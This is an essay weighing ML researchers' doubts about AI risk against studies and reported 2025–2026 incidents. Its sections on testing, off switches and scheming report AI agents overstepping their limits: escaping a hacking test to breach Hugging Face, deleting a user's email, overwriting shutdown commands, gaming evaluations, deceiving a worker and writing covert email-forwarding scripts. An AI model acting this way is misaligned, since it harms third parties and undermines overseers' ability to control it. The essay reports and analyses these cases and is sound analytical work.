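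Some people in effective altruism had much firmer doubts. Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 members of the movement (EAs) for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*. They either didn't think AGI could plausibly lead to human extinction or thought the movement overrated AI safety. He turned away anyone who held neither view, so the interviews can't show how common such doubts were. A little under half of those interviewed used AI or ML in at least part of their jobs.

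Forty percent of them had spent at least 100 hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety, and only 10 percent had spent less than ten. Trötzmüller thought some doubters had never come across a good answer to their objection and had stopped thinking about it. That may be true of some, but it's a poor explanation for people who had spent 100 hours on the subject, or for Ada-Maaria.

Some interviewees thought alignment would be easy, and others thought it was impossible. One trusted the "amazing people" already in the field to prevent a disaster, while another thought small research institutes would find nothing important because they had no access to the models that mattered. Trötzmüller didn't count how often each argument came up.

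Many of the objections were about the people making the case for AI safety. One interviewee said the community around Yudkowsky looked like cults they had seen. Another distrusted AI researchers who said their own problem was the most important one. A third thought fear and the hope of status drew people to AI safety, and that they then used their intelligence to justify the choice. Someone who read reports by the charity evaluator GiveWell before donating wanted something as concrete from safety researchers, and was tired of Yudkowsky's short stories. A more technical argument about instrumental convergence wouldn't address any of these complaints, though published results that outsiders can check might address the last.

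Trötzmüller hoped to improve how advocates explain AI safety. A commenter on *Why EAs are skeptical about AI safety* was wary of modelling a follow-up project on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts misinformation about climate change. Climate scientists broadly agree that people are causing global warming. If there was no similar agreement about AI, the commenter suggested more basic work on the arguments.

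A third member of the movement examined his own doubts and ended up more convinced. In *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk* (2022), he separates the reasons that should affect his estimate of the risk from those that shouldn't. The second group includes his taste for contrarian opinions, his dislike of Yudkowsky's style and his wish to have children, since he found it hard to accept that AI would be the most likely reason for them to die young. He had also distrusted worried AI experts because the conclusion suited them, and worried non-experts because they didn't know enough, which together would have ruled out everyone who was worried.

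He still thought several of his doubts might be justified: predictions about technology are often wrong, many intelligent people disagree with the case, and a story that ends in either utopia or death looks a lot like a religion.

He and Ada-Maaria describe similar discomfort, including fear of what their conclusions would mean for a movement they liked. But he had long been interested in AI risk and accepted a short argument for it: people can probably build AI more intelligent than themselves, will fairly likely do so this century, and the results could be very good or very bad. When he discounted his feelings, he still had that argument. She doubted its first steps, so understanding her feelings better didn't lead her to a conclusion.

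Ada-Maaria ended her essay by looking for someone who would explain their thinking to her and listen to hers. The blog post *AI Safety* (2024) describes roughly this kind of conversation, between the blogger and an advocate who was looking for people unconvinced that AI could take control from humanity. The blogger had met few of the arguments before, found the discussion interesting, and remained sceptical.

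People who consider safety work and decline it seldom have a reason to publish an account of their decision, so they are easy to miss. Ada-Maaria describes a friend who nearly fits this description, an algorithms researcher who asked her for books on effective altruism. He read *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and the rest of her list. He thought *Superintelligence* was "a bit nuts" and Russell was "clearly not a madman", but couldn't see why Russell took the risk so seriously when the machine-learning professor at their university didn't. He was open to doing more in effective altruism but decided that AI was "too weird" and that he would stay out of it.

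### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio had been interested in the possible harms of AI for about a decade before he became one of the best-known people warning about them. In an August 2023 essay, quoted in a forum linkpost, he says he had long ignored how others might use his research because the work was purely academic and the results "seemed so far from human capabilities". He now thought he had been "wrong and short-sighted" and had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

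Yoshua Bengio changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, his first reaction was "visceral", and he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. He compared this to believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

A new product seems to have changed his mind more than a new argument did. This fits the shift in the AI Impacts forecasts after ChatGPT. It also suggests why Ada-Maaria's reading had so little effect. A book can explain why a very capable system would be dangerous, but it can't do much to convince practitioners that such a system is coming when the models they work with keep failing.

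One of Trötzmüller's interviewees had suspected that people defend AI risk for prestige. Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". This is easy to believe because he had spent his career on the technology, but his sincerity doesn't make his estimate of the risk right.

His memory of his earlier reasons may be less reliable, because he described them after changing his mind, when it would be natural to remember an old opinion as careless. He may have been too hard on himself, since the AI systems of ten years earlier really were weak. Parts of Ada-Maaria's account are more trustworthy because she quotes messages she wrote about the two books just after finishing them.

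News coverage can also oversimplify a researcher's change of mind. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio complains about a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never made that statement. He wrote the essay partly to explain what he had felt and partly to ask how reasonable colleagues with the same values could disagree so strongly about existential risk.

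### Leaving, staying and signing in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon complained that Anthropic believes it is the only responsible AI company and is therefore racing to build superintelligence before the others.

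A common reason for worried employees to stay is that if someone is going to build these systems, it had better be a careful company. Coxon objects that a company that thinks this way will race as hard as any other. He could be right about the effect even if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, because they can respond only to how fast it moves.

The next day other prominent researchers backed his warning. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In 2019 Christiano had told Wiblin that people would more likely than not find a good solution to alignment. The two views are consistent, since a risk well below one half can still be meaningful. So he may have changed his mind more about the timing than about the problem.

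Other researchers have similar fears but keep building AI. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed for a podcast, has spent time at the parties and conferences of people who work in AI. Many of them expect AI to displace workers on a large scale, and some think there is a chance that it will kill everyone. Sun met one person who thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans do, though she doesn't believe this view is common inside the companies. She interviewed people off the record, which probably made them franker but prevents anyone else from checking what they said.

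Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has also interviewed researchers about these choices, including Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda, who explains why he stays. Palisade found them through its own contacts. People who know a safety organisation have probably thought about the risk more than most of their colleagues, so their accounts are a poor guide to why the typical engineer stays.

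Employees can also protest without leaving. They could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for tools to pace AI development, without resigning. Staying after signing isn't necessarily hypocritical, because an engineer who expects to be replaced within a month has little reason to think resigning would slow her company, but can still want a rule that slows every company. Resigning makes more sense for someone who thinks their presence makes the company look responsible, or that a public warning will do more good than anything they could achieve inside.

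The signatures show what people will put their names to, which is better evidence than an anonymous survey answer, but they don't show how many colleagues saw the letter and refused to sign, or agreed with it but were afraid to. Resignations are even harder to interpret as a measure of opinion, because someone who leaves over safety may make headlines while equally worried colleagues who stay go unnoticed.

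## Whether the common doubts about AI risk hold up

Resignations and signatures show how strongly some people feel about AI risk, but not that the doubters are wrong. Many of the doubts that ML researchers raised with Gates are predictions about the technology or the people who build it, and events in 2025 and 2026 have tested several of them. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, and to spread about as slowly. They know the opposing case well, since Narayanan advised on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and Kapoor helped write it.

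### AGI is too far off, or needs methods nobody has

AI researchers have often believed they were close to human-level AI. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped ten men could make significant progress in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor compare each solved benchmark to a false summit. They add that researchers crowd around popular ideas, having neglected neural networks for decades and now mostly building on one design, the transformer, despite its known limitations. A problem that looks like a single missing step, such as learning from few examples, may turn out to require many.

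They also argue that even a sudden advance in AI methods would change the economy slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they rearranged their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Measured progress since then has been very fast. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later cut its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, which delays the trend by only about a month. On two difficult benchmarks, models also went from getting almost no answers right to getting most of them right. The mathematics scores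 below come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve, come from the ARC Prize Foundation.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR task length | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
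| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable because the organisers corrected many of the problems between measurements. METR also says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. They point out that GPT-4's high marks on the American bar exam were a poor guide to whether it could practise law. METR's figures also require a model to succeed only half the time, which is a low standard for a worker. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the length of programming tasks that agents could do reliably at about half an hour, when METR's figure for one leading model was already over five hours. The benchmarks are therefore good evidence that current methods have not stalled, but much weaker evidence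 that AI will soon transform the economy.

The essay also makes testable predictions, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a similar test, arguing that people often give to charity voluntarily. If donations are excluded for that reason, the new result doesn't contradict their prediction, but the prediction is narrower than a casual reader would assume.

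Forecasts of AGI still differ by decades. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The median respondent in the latest AI Impacts survey gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that one Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" covers only exam performance.

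The objection that AGI is too far off to worry about has weakened. Nobody has shown that current methods will lead to AGI, and it may not arrive until 2050. But a doctoral student who starts now will still be in mid-career then, so even the slower forecasts put the problem within her working life. She could ignore it as too distant only if she were confident that the faster forecasts are wrong.

### Ordinary development will solve alignment

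Rohin Shah gave the best version of this argument in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) summarizes his reasons and those of other relatively optimistic researchers. Shah expected AI to improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in ways that threatened everyone. He assumed that developers would learn from each small failure and not "just hack around it". Adam Gleave, another interviewee, added that many commercial products need solutions to narrower versions of the same problems, and that far more people would work on safety when the danger was nearer.

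As Bergal understands it, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagree with both of Shah's assumptions. They think that AI may improve in a sudden jump, leaving no time for small failures, and that companies under pressure will fix the symptom and redeploy the system. Gleave had some sympathy with this view. He thought AI researchers had become almost obsessed with "flashy results", and he trusted aeronautical engineers more to get safety right by default.

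Bergal noticed that these arguments weren't especially technical. Whether a company stops to fix a fault properly is a question about institutions, and she thought economists or sociologists might answer it better than safety researchers. An ML researcher's training doesn't help much either. Shah said that seeing how institutions handled new problems could change his mind.

In 2026, systems did fail in limited ways first, as Shah expected, and developers responded. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), and Reuters reported that it had shelved a planned release after internal safety tests. These costly decisions support Shah's view, but they came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and further problems had appeared in the meantime.

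A later case shows how hard it is to fix such faults, because a repair for one safety problem may have caused another. The Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to make models resist prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads).

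Whether ordinary AI development will solve alignment is still an open question. But the possibility gives individual researchers less reason to stay out of safety work than it seems to, because ordinary development can solve alignment only if some of the people doing it work on alignment. Gleave believed much of the optimistic case and still thought it worth laying foundations for later researchers.

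### Testing will catch the failures

Some of the researchers Gates interviewed expected developers to find dangerous behaviour before release. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of this claim. They want audits before release, monitoring afterwards, and people ready to step in when a system behaves unexpectedly. They regard deception by a model as an important engineering problem that developers already test for.

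Their essay also gives good examples of failed testing. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal checks but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave the answer away during testing. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because nobody had expected users to talk to it for so long. Narayanan and Kapoor use such failures to explain why hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly. The failures also show that a developer can test a system and miss an obvious fault. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and detect that they are being tested.

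In the summer of 2026 some tests themselves caused harm. While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts over a million AI models. The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, and according to the Hindustan Times OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who was behind it. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

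On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Days later the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs with OpenAI and Anthropic agents. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the test conditions as permissive and says real external systems were involved. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

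In these incidents, the testers had asked the agents to hack something, and in some runs they had switched off the models' safeguards, so we can't use the 8 percent rate to estimate how often an office assistant will misbehave. METR read the Hugging Face attack as mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, and OpenAI called it a byproduct of the models' efforts to solve the test, so neither attributed it to an AI system wanting power.

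Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the company simply failed at its job. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she says "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the incident. She may well be right, but relying on testing means relying on companies to test competently, and OpenAI is one of the richest and most experienced of them.

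The incident also raises a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a sceptical essay, reports that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model. No customer had adopted that model, so slow adoption couldn't have protected Hugging Face from it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent tools and computing power is a kind of deployment, but then deployment can begin long before any regulator or customer sees the product.

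There is therefore much less reason than before to expect tests to catch failures before anyone gets hurt. Tests still find many faults, though, and improving them is a large part of safety research.

### We can switch a misbehaving system off

A program runs on a machine that somebody owns, and the owner can switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor build a broader strategy on this kind of control. Growing capability leads to disaster only if a system also gains power over the world, so they would limit that power and worry less about the system's goals. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit.

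The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the attack an early case of AI that has "gone rogue", but notes that the models never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could presumably have stopped them by shutting those computers down, but nobody there knew about the attack while it was happening.

An off switch can also be out of reach. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete, and it began deleting them. By her account, quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". She lost some email. The same delay with an agent that moves money could cost far more.

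Members of Congress responded to the July attack by proposing an AI kill switch, according to Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*. The switch would do little without better monitoring, which ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says was lacking in all the documented cases.

The long-run worry is that people will hand over so much to AI systems that they can't consider switching them off. A hospital that runs its wards with AI can't shut it down for an afternoon to investigate an odd reading. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to remove human steps an "ever-present temptation", but expect the resulting errors to limit it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their view that control without alignment is enough. At a conference in November, Stuart Russell asked how people could keep power forever over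 entities far more powerful than themselves.

There is also some laboratory evidence that models resist shutdown, though it is weaker than it sounds. In one experiment, researchers gave models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that such models have received two conflicting instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed. The paper is right that the result doesn't reveal a wish to survive, but an off switch is unreliable if it works only when the model resolves a conflict correctly.

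People can still switch off the hardware that today's AI systems run on. But this has become a weaker reason not to worry, because it assumes that someone will notice the problem in time and can accept the consequences of shutting the system down.

### Designers won't write such objectives

Some researchers thought nobody would build Gates's "CEO AI", which is told to maximise profit. They have a point, because developers now rarely write down a bare objective. Gleave had already noticed in 2019 that researchers were moving from hand-written rewards to imitation of people, which gives systems a lot of common sense that nobody has to spell out. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying.

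But harmful behaviour doesn't require a harmful objective. Yue had clearly told her agent not to act until she said so, and it had followed the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software seems to have lost the rule when it compressed all that mail to fit the model's working memory. OpenAI's testers hadn't asked for a break-in at Hugging Face either.

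SmarterArticles also describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, who ran agents thousands of times and found that the agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate must depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose, so it would be a mistake to apply it to agents in general. Even a rate a tenth as high would matter to a company that runs thousands of tasks a day.

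Summerfield and colleagues are sceptical about much of the research on misbehaving AI, but they accept the underlying point. They cite a large literature on systems that go wrong because their designers specified the reward badly. They also note that agents already form intermediate goals without instruction. For example, an agent asked to fix some code may decide by itself to download a software library. This is a mild form of instrumental convergence, and it is usually what the user wants.

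Of all the technical doubts, this one has weakened most. It is still uncertain how far-reaching intermediate goals are. The July agents looked for information that would help with a test, and that aim presumably had no use once the test was over. These incidents contain no good evidence of a lasting drive for resources.

### Humans are misaligned too

People lie, cheat and pursue their own interests, and societies survive this with laws, audits and competition. Some of the people Gates interviewed concluded that misaligned AI would be no worse. Narayanan and Kapoor make a historical version of the argument. American steamboat operators, meatpackers, mine owners and clothing manufacturers once competed at the expense of safety because somebody else paid for the accidents, and regulation largely ended this by making the companies pay. With self-driving cars, they say, the cautious company has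 done best. Waymo leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

The Foundation for American Innovation takes a similar view of the Hugging Face attack, calling it a "normal accident". The sociologist Charles Perrow used that phrase for failures that complicated, tightly connected systems produce from time to time even when no single part is unusually bad.

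Copies of one model share its flaws, so they can all fail at once, unlike a workforce of separate people. Suppose a bank employs 1,000 clerks, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of stealing this year. About ten will steal, and there is almost no chance that more than thirty will. Now suppose the bank replaces them with 1,000 copies of one model, which has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that makes it move money wrongly under certain market conditions. The expected number of flawed clerks is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that none are flawed and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 are. If they are flawed and those conditions arise, all 1,000 will move money wrongly on the same day.

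Real agents don't behave quite so uniformly, since only about 700 of the 1,200 in July joined the attack. Still, 700 human contractors would hardly have joined one over a single weekend. Unlike a clerk, a program also isn't deterred by the threat of prison, so the law has to act on the company that runs it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data, and they blame the concentration of power more than the technology. They recommend decentralisation, which would help if the separate companies also used different models.

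The comparison with people is a valid reason to hold AI companies responsible, as other industries are, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the harm AI could do.

### Misuse and present harms matter more

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself, and many practitioners agree. The Austin ML Journal Club, a machine-learning reading group in Texas, discussed their essay and wrote in its summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that the argument "validates what many of us have been feeling". The pressing issues for the group were careful deployment, institutional safeguards, and the gap between benchmark scores and what a model can do in production.

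Part of this is a factual claim about which dangers are largest, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed experts on that question. On a five-point scale of expected severity by 2030, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied for first at 3.49. Weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information made up the rest of the top five. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe if things continued as usual. When they assumed that governments and companies took practical precautions, they still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, including inequality and unemployment as well as environmental harm.

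Both sides can cite this ranking, because the survey's "dangerous capabilities" category covers abilities such as deception and hacking whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or a misaligned system. An expert who cared only about misuse could have rated the category as highly as one who feared a takeover.

Better forecasts wouldn't end the disagreement, because researchers who agree about the risk can still have different priorities. Two researchers might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent. One thinks her first duty is to people already being denied loans or medical care because of faulty software, and she knows how to help them this year. The other gives people not yet born as much weight as people alive today. No experiment on a language model would show that either priority is mistaken. They might also disagree about whether safety research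 achieves anything, but evidence could help settle that.

The dispute is mainly about values. A researcher can accept every technical claim in the case for safety work and still reasonably choose to spend her career on something else.

### The claims are speculation without evidence

Summerfield and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, compare the study of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They define scheming as a system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The ape research also began with astonishing reports. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers lived with their animals, badly wanted to succeed, and collected the most impressive anecdotes.

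Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded and counted every sign his chimpanzee, Nim, made. He found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory, and language that implies more than the results support. In a famous story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but the researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. In another study, models gave wrong answers after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In a third, a model blackmailed a fictional employee in a scenario that ruled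 out other ways of reaching its goal.

These critics accept some of this work. They agree, for example, that OpenAI's o3 cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the position in 74 percent of its games. They also think scheming is possible in principle, and they want better experiments because they think the risk deserves serious study.

The summer's incidents answer some of these criticisms. Hugging Face is a real company, and no researcher had written a story to lead the agents there. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the attack a turning point and, as far as she knows, the first cyberattack that AI had "conceived, designed, and executed" (Toner, 2026). The newer tests also measure how often agents overstep, as Terrace did and his predecessors had not. The count of 10 in 122 runs comes from the critics' own institute.

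Much of the criticism still applies to how people talk about the attack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as three successive "AI civilisations" with secret messages and acts of self-sacrifice. VUB, a university in Brussels, reports that its professor Ann Dooms wrote an article about this kind of humanlike description. Khlaaf thinks talk of autonomous machines benefits OpenAI by making the company look less to blame and its products more powerful. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, worries that the hype will lead regulators to choose the wrong remedies.

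Each side also suspects the other's motives. Summerfield and colleagues warn that safety researchers form a close community whose members may see what they fear. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeals to people because they want it to be true, and its author admits to wanting that too. Companies have motives too. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides, which would mean that published work understates the evidence of danger. Since everyone involved has some reason to be biased, these suspicions don't help much to decide who is right.

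There is now good evidence that AI agents sometimes do serious things their users never authorised, so calling this speculation is out of date. The evidence that they secretly pursue goals of their own still comes mostly from artificial scenarios, and predictions of human extinction extrapolate further from that. Doubts about these last two claims are still reasonable, though weak evidence of a danger doesn't show that AI is safe. Researchers could get better evidence by giving agents an easy, permitted way to reach a goal and counting how often they still take the forbidden one.

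## Tests of which explanations researchers accept

Perhaps most ML researchers stay out of safety work because nobody has explained it to them well. They may never have heard the arguments, or may have heard them in an off-putting form, such as a philosopher's thought experiment. Advocates have a reason to like this explanation, since it means better writing could solve the problem. It also fits what some academics remember. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and Saphra compared the suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

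If the explanation is right, researchers who read a good account of the risk should become more worried, and some should then change their work. A few small studies have looked at the effect on opinions. There is even less evidence about the effect on work, and most of it comes from people recalling their own conversations or following up on them later.

### What conference authors liked reading

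For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave about 28 researchers the same eight essays and talks introducing AI safety, in the same order. They picked the researchers at random from authors at three leading ML conferences in 2021. The organisers estimated that the material would take about three and a half hours. The researchers rated each piece from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

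| Reading | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Vael Gates, a talk on the interviews with ML researchers | 2nd | joint 2nd | 2nd |
| Sam Bowman, on why language-processing researchers should engage with safety | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | 3rd |
| John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | joint 4th |
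| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | joint 4th |
| Paul Christiano, a talk on current alignment work | joint 6th | not ranked | joint 4th |
| Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | joint 6th | joint last | joint 4th |
| Joe Carlsmith, a talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | last | joint last | last |

On the three scales combined, Steinhardt ranked first, followed by Gates and Bowman, then Schulman and Russell, with Cotra and Carlsmith last. The researchers weren't hostile to the subject, since they gave Steinhardt an average of 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, both well above neutral.

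That gap of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. Each average has a standard error of 0.2, and a commenter calculated that two equally popular readings would differ by at least this much about 29 percent of the time. The calculation treats the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people. Comparing each person's own two ratings would be a more sensitive test, but the gap would be convincing only if those ratings were strongly correlated (above about 0.7). So Steinhardt may not be the favourite. Carlsmith's last place is more believable because he came last or joint last on every scale.

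In their written comments, researchers said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and any emphasis on fear or existential risk, and asked for realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. The results were awkward for advocates, because the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith are popular in the effective altruism movement, and Gates and Burns themselves thought they were excellent. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical primers, papers, and lists of problems that an ML researcher could start on immediately.

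### What a liking score measures

People can enjoy an essay without changing their beliefs. Several commenters said the study should have included a question about how much each reading changed people's minds. One pointed out that an essay unrelated to AI risk could have won.

Steinhardt's series came fairly close to that. The researchers read its introduction and first three posts, and only the last of these dealt with AI risk at any length. An earlier one, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, describes how AI systems gain new kinds of ability when developers just add more data, computing power or training. In one example, a neural network was trained on logic and arithmetic problems. After 1,000 steps it got all its training examples right and almost everything else wrong. After around 100,000 steps its accuracy on new problems suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was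 nearly perfect. An ML researcher can agree with all of this without changing anything about their work.

However, the content of the readings doesn't fully explain the ranking. Gates's talk dealt with alignment and catastrophe throughout and still came second. It reported what other ML researchers thought of the arguments, so it covered objections the audience was likely to have. Readers may also have rated it generously because they knew Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet, though Gates thought they seemed quite happy to criticise.

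The authors' status may also explain the results, because the readings carried their names. Researchers may dismiss a stranger's claim as speculative when they would find it deep from a Berkeley professor. One commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted there would be enough money or researchers to test it. Status can't be the only influence, since Gates isn't an AI researcher and wrote a reading that ranked above the one by Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook. Christiano's reading did poorly despite his technical credentials.

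The fixed order makes the ranking even harder to interpret. Everyone read Carlsmith's argument for existential risk right after Steinhardt's series, and may have judged it by comparison. Someone who started with Carlsmith might have read the rest in a different mood.

### Choosing arguments for appeal or for truth

One commenter objected that the study seemed to assume the arguments were correct and question only their framing, when people who know ML well might have good reasons for other priorities. Another replied that researchers may have different goals, since someone who cares mostly about their own career can rationally keep working on ordinary AI even if the risk is high.

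The researchers' own complaints support the objection. Someone who asks for empirical evidence is saying that the argument lacks support, and a friendlier tone doesn't change that. In 2022 there was little evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems.

Readers disagreed more sharply about what to do with the results. One suggested introducing the subject in the least controversial way possible, so that researchers would start thinking about it and perhaps reach the case for existential risk by themselves some months later. Another found this alarming and thought advocates should choose arguments because they are true, since a technique for making people receptive works equally well for false conclusions. The first reader replied that they had never suggested saying anything untrue and would be happy for sceptics to use the same approach on them.

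I.e. the dispute is partly about what an advocate may leave out.

 

If an advocate tests ten essays and circulates the most popular one, readers' agreement with it is poor evidence that the essay is right, because a well-written bad argument would also have done well. Explaining true things in an order that suits the listener seems harmless if the listener eventually hears all of them, but leaving some out is not harmless when it changes what people do. An engineer who hears only that safety research makes models more reliable may spend two years on a reliability problem and never learn that the person who recruited her was worried about something else.

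### Field's reading experiment

Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked the question that the commenters wanted answered. After his respondents had rated the nine statements about AI, they read a short passage and rated the statements again. He based the statements on objections in 42 of Gates's interview transcripts, so they were doubts that researchers really have. The survey software gave each person one of four passages at random:

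- Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which had also been in the 2022 study.
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a famous warning that is mostly about other technologies.
- Part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which Field chose for its vivid and emotional picture of the near future.
- A WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI. It mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, and served as the control.

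After reading the passages, people were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned. The changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and no passage clearly changed opinions more than the others. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing.

Field suggests that people hold robust worldviews and may get defensive when someone challenges them. His experiment was too small to show this. Of the 111 people who took part, 87 got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal. Answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on the five-point scale. The standard error of the difference between two groups is therefore

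1.2 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.36

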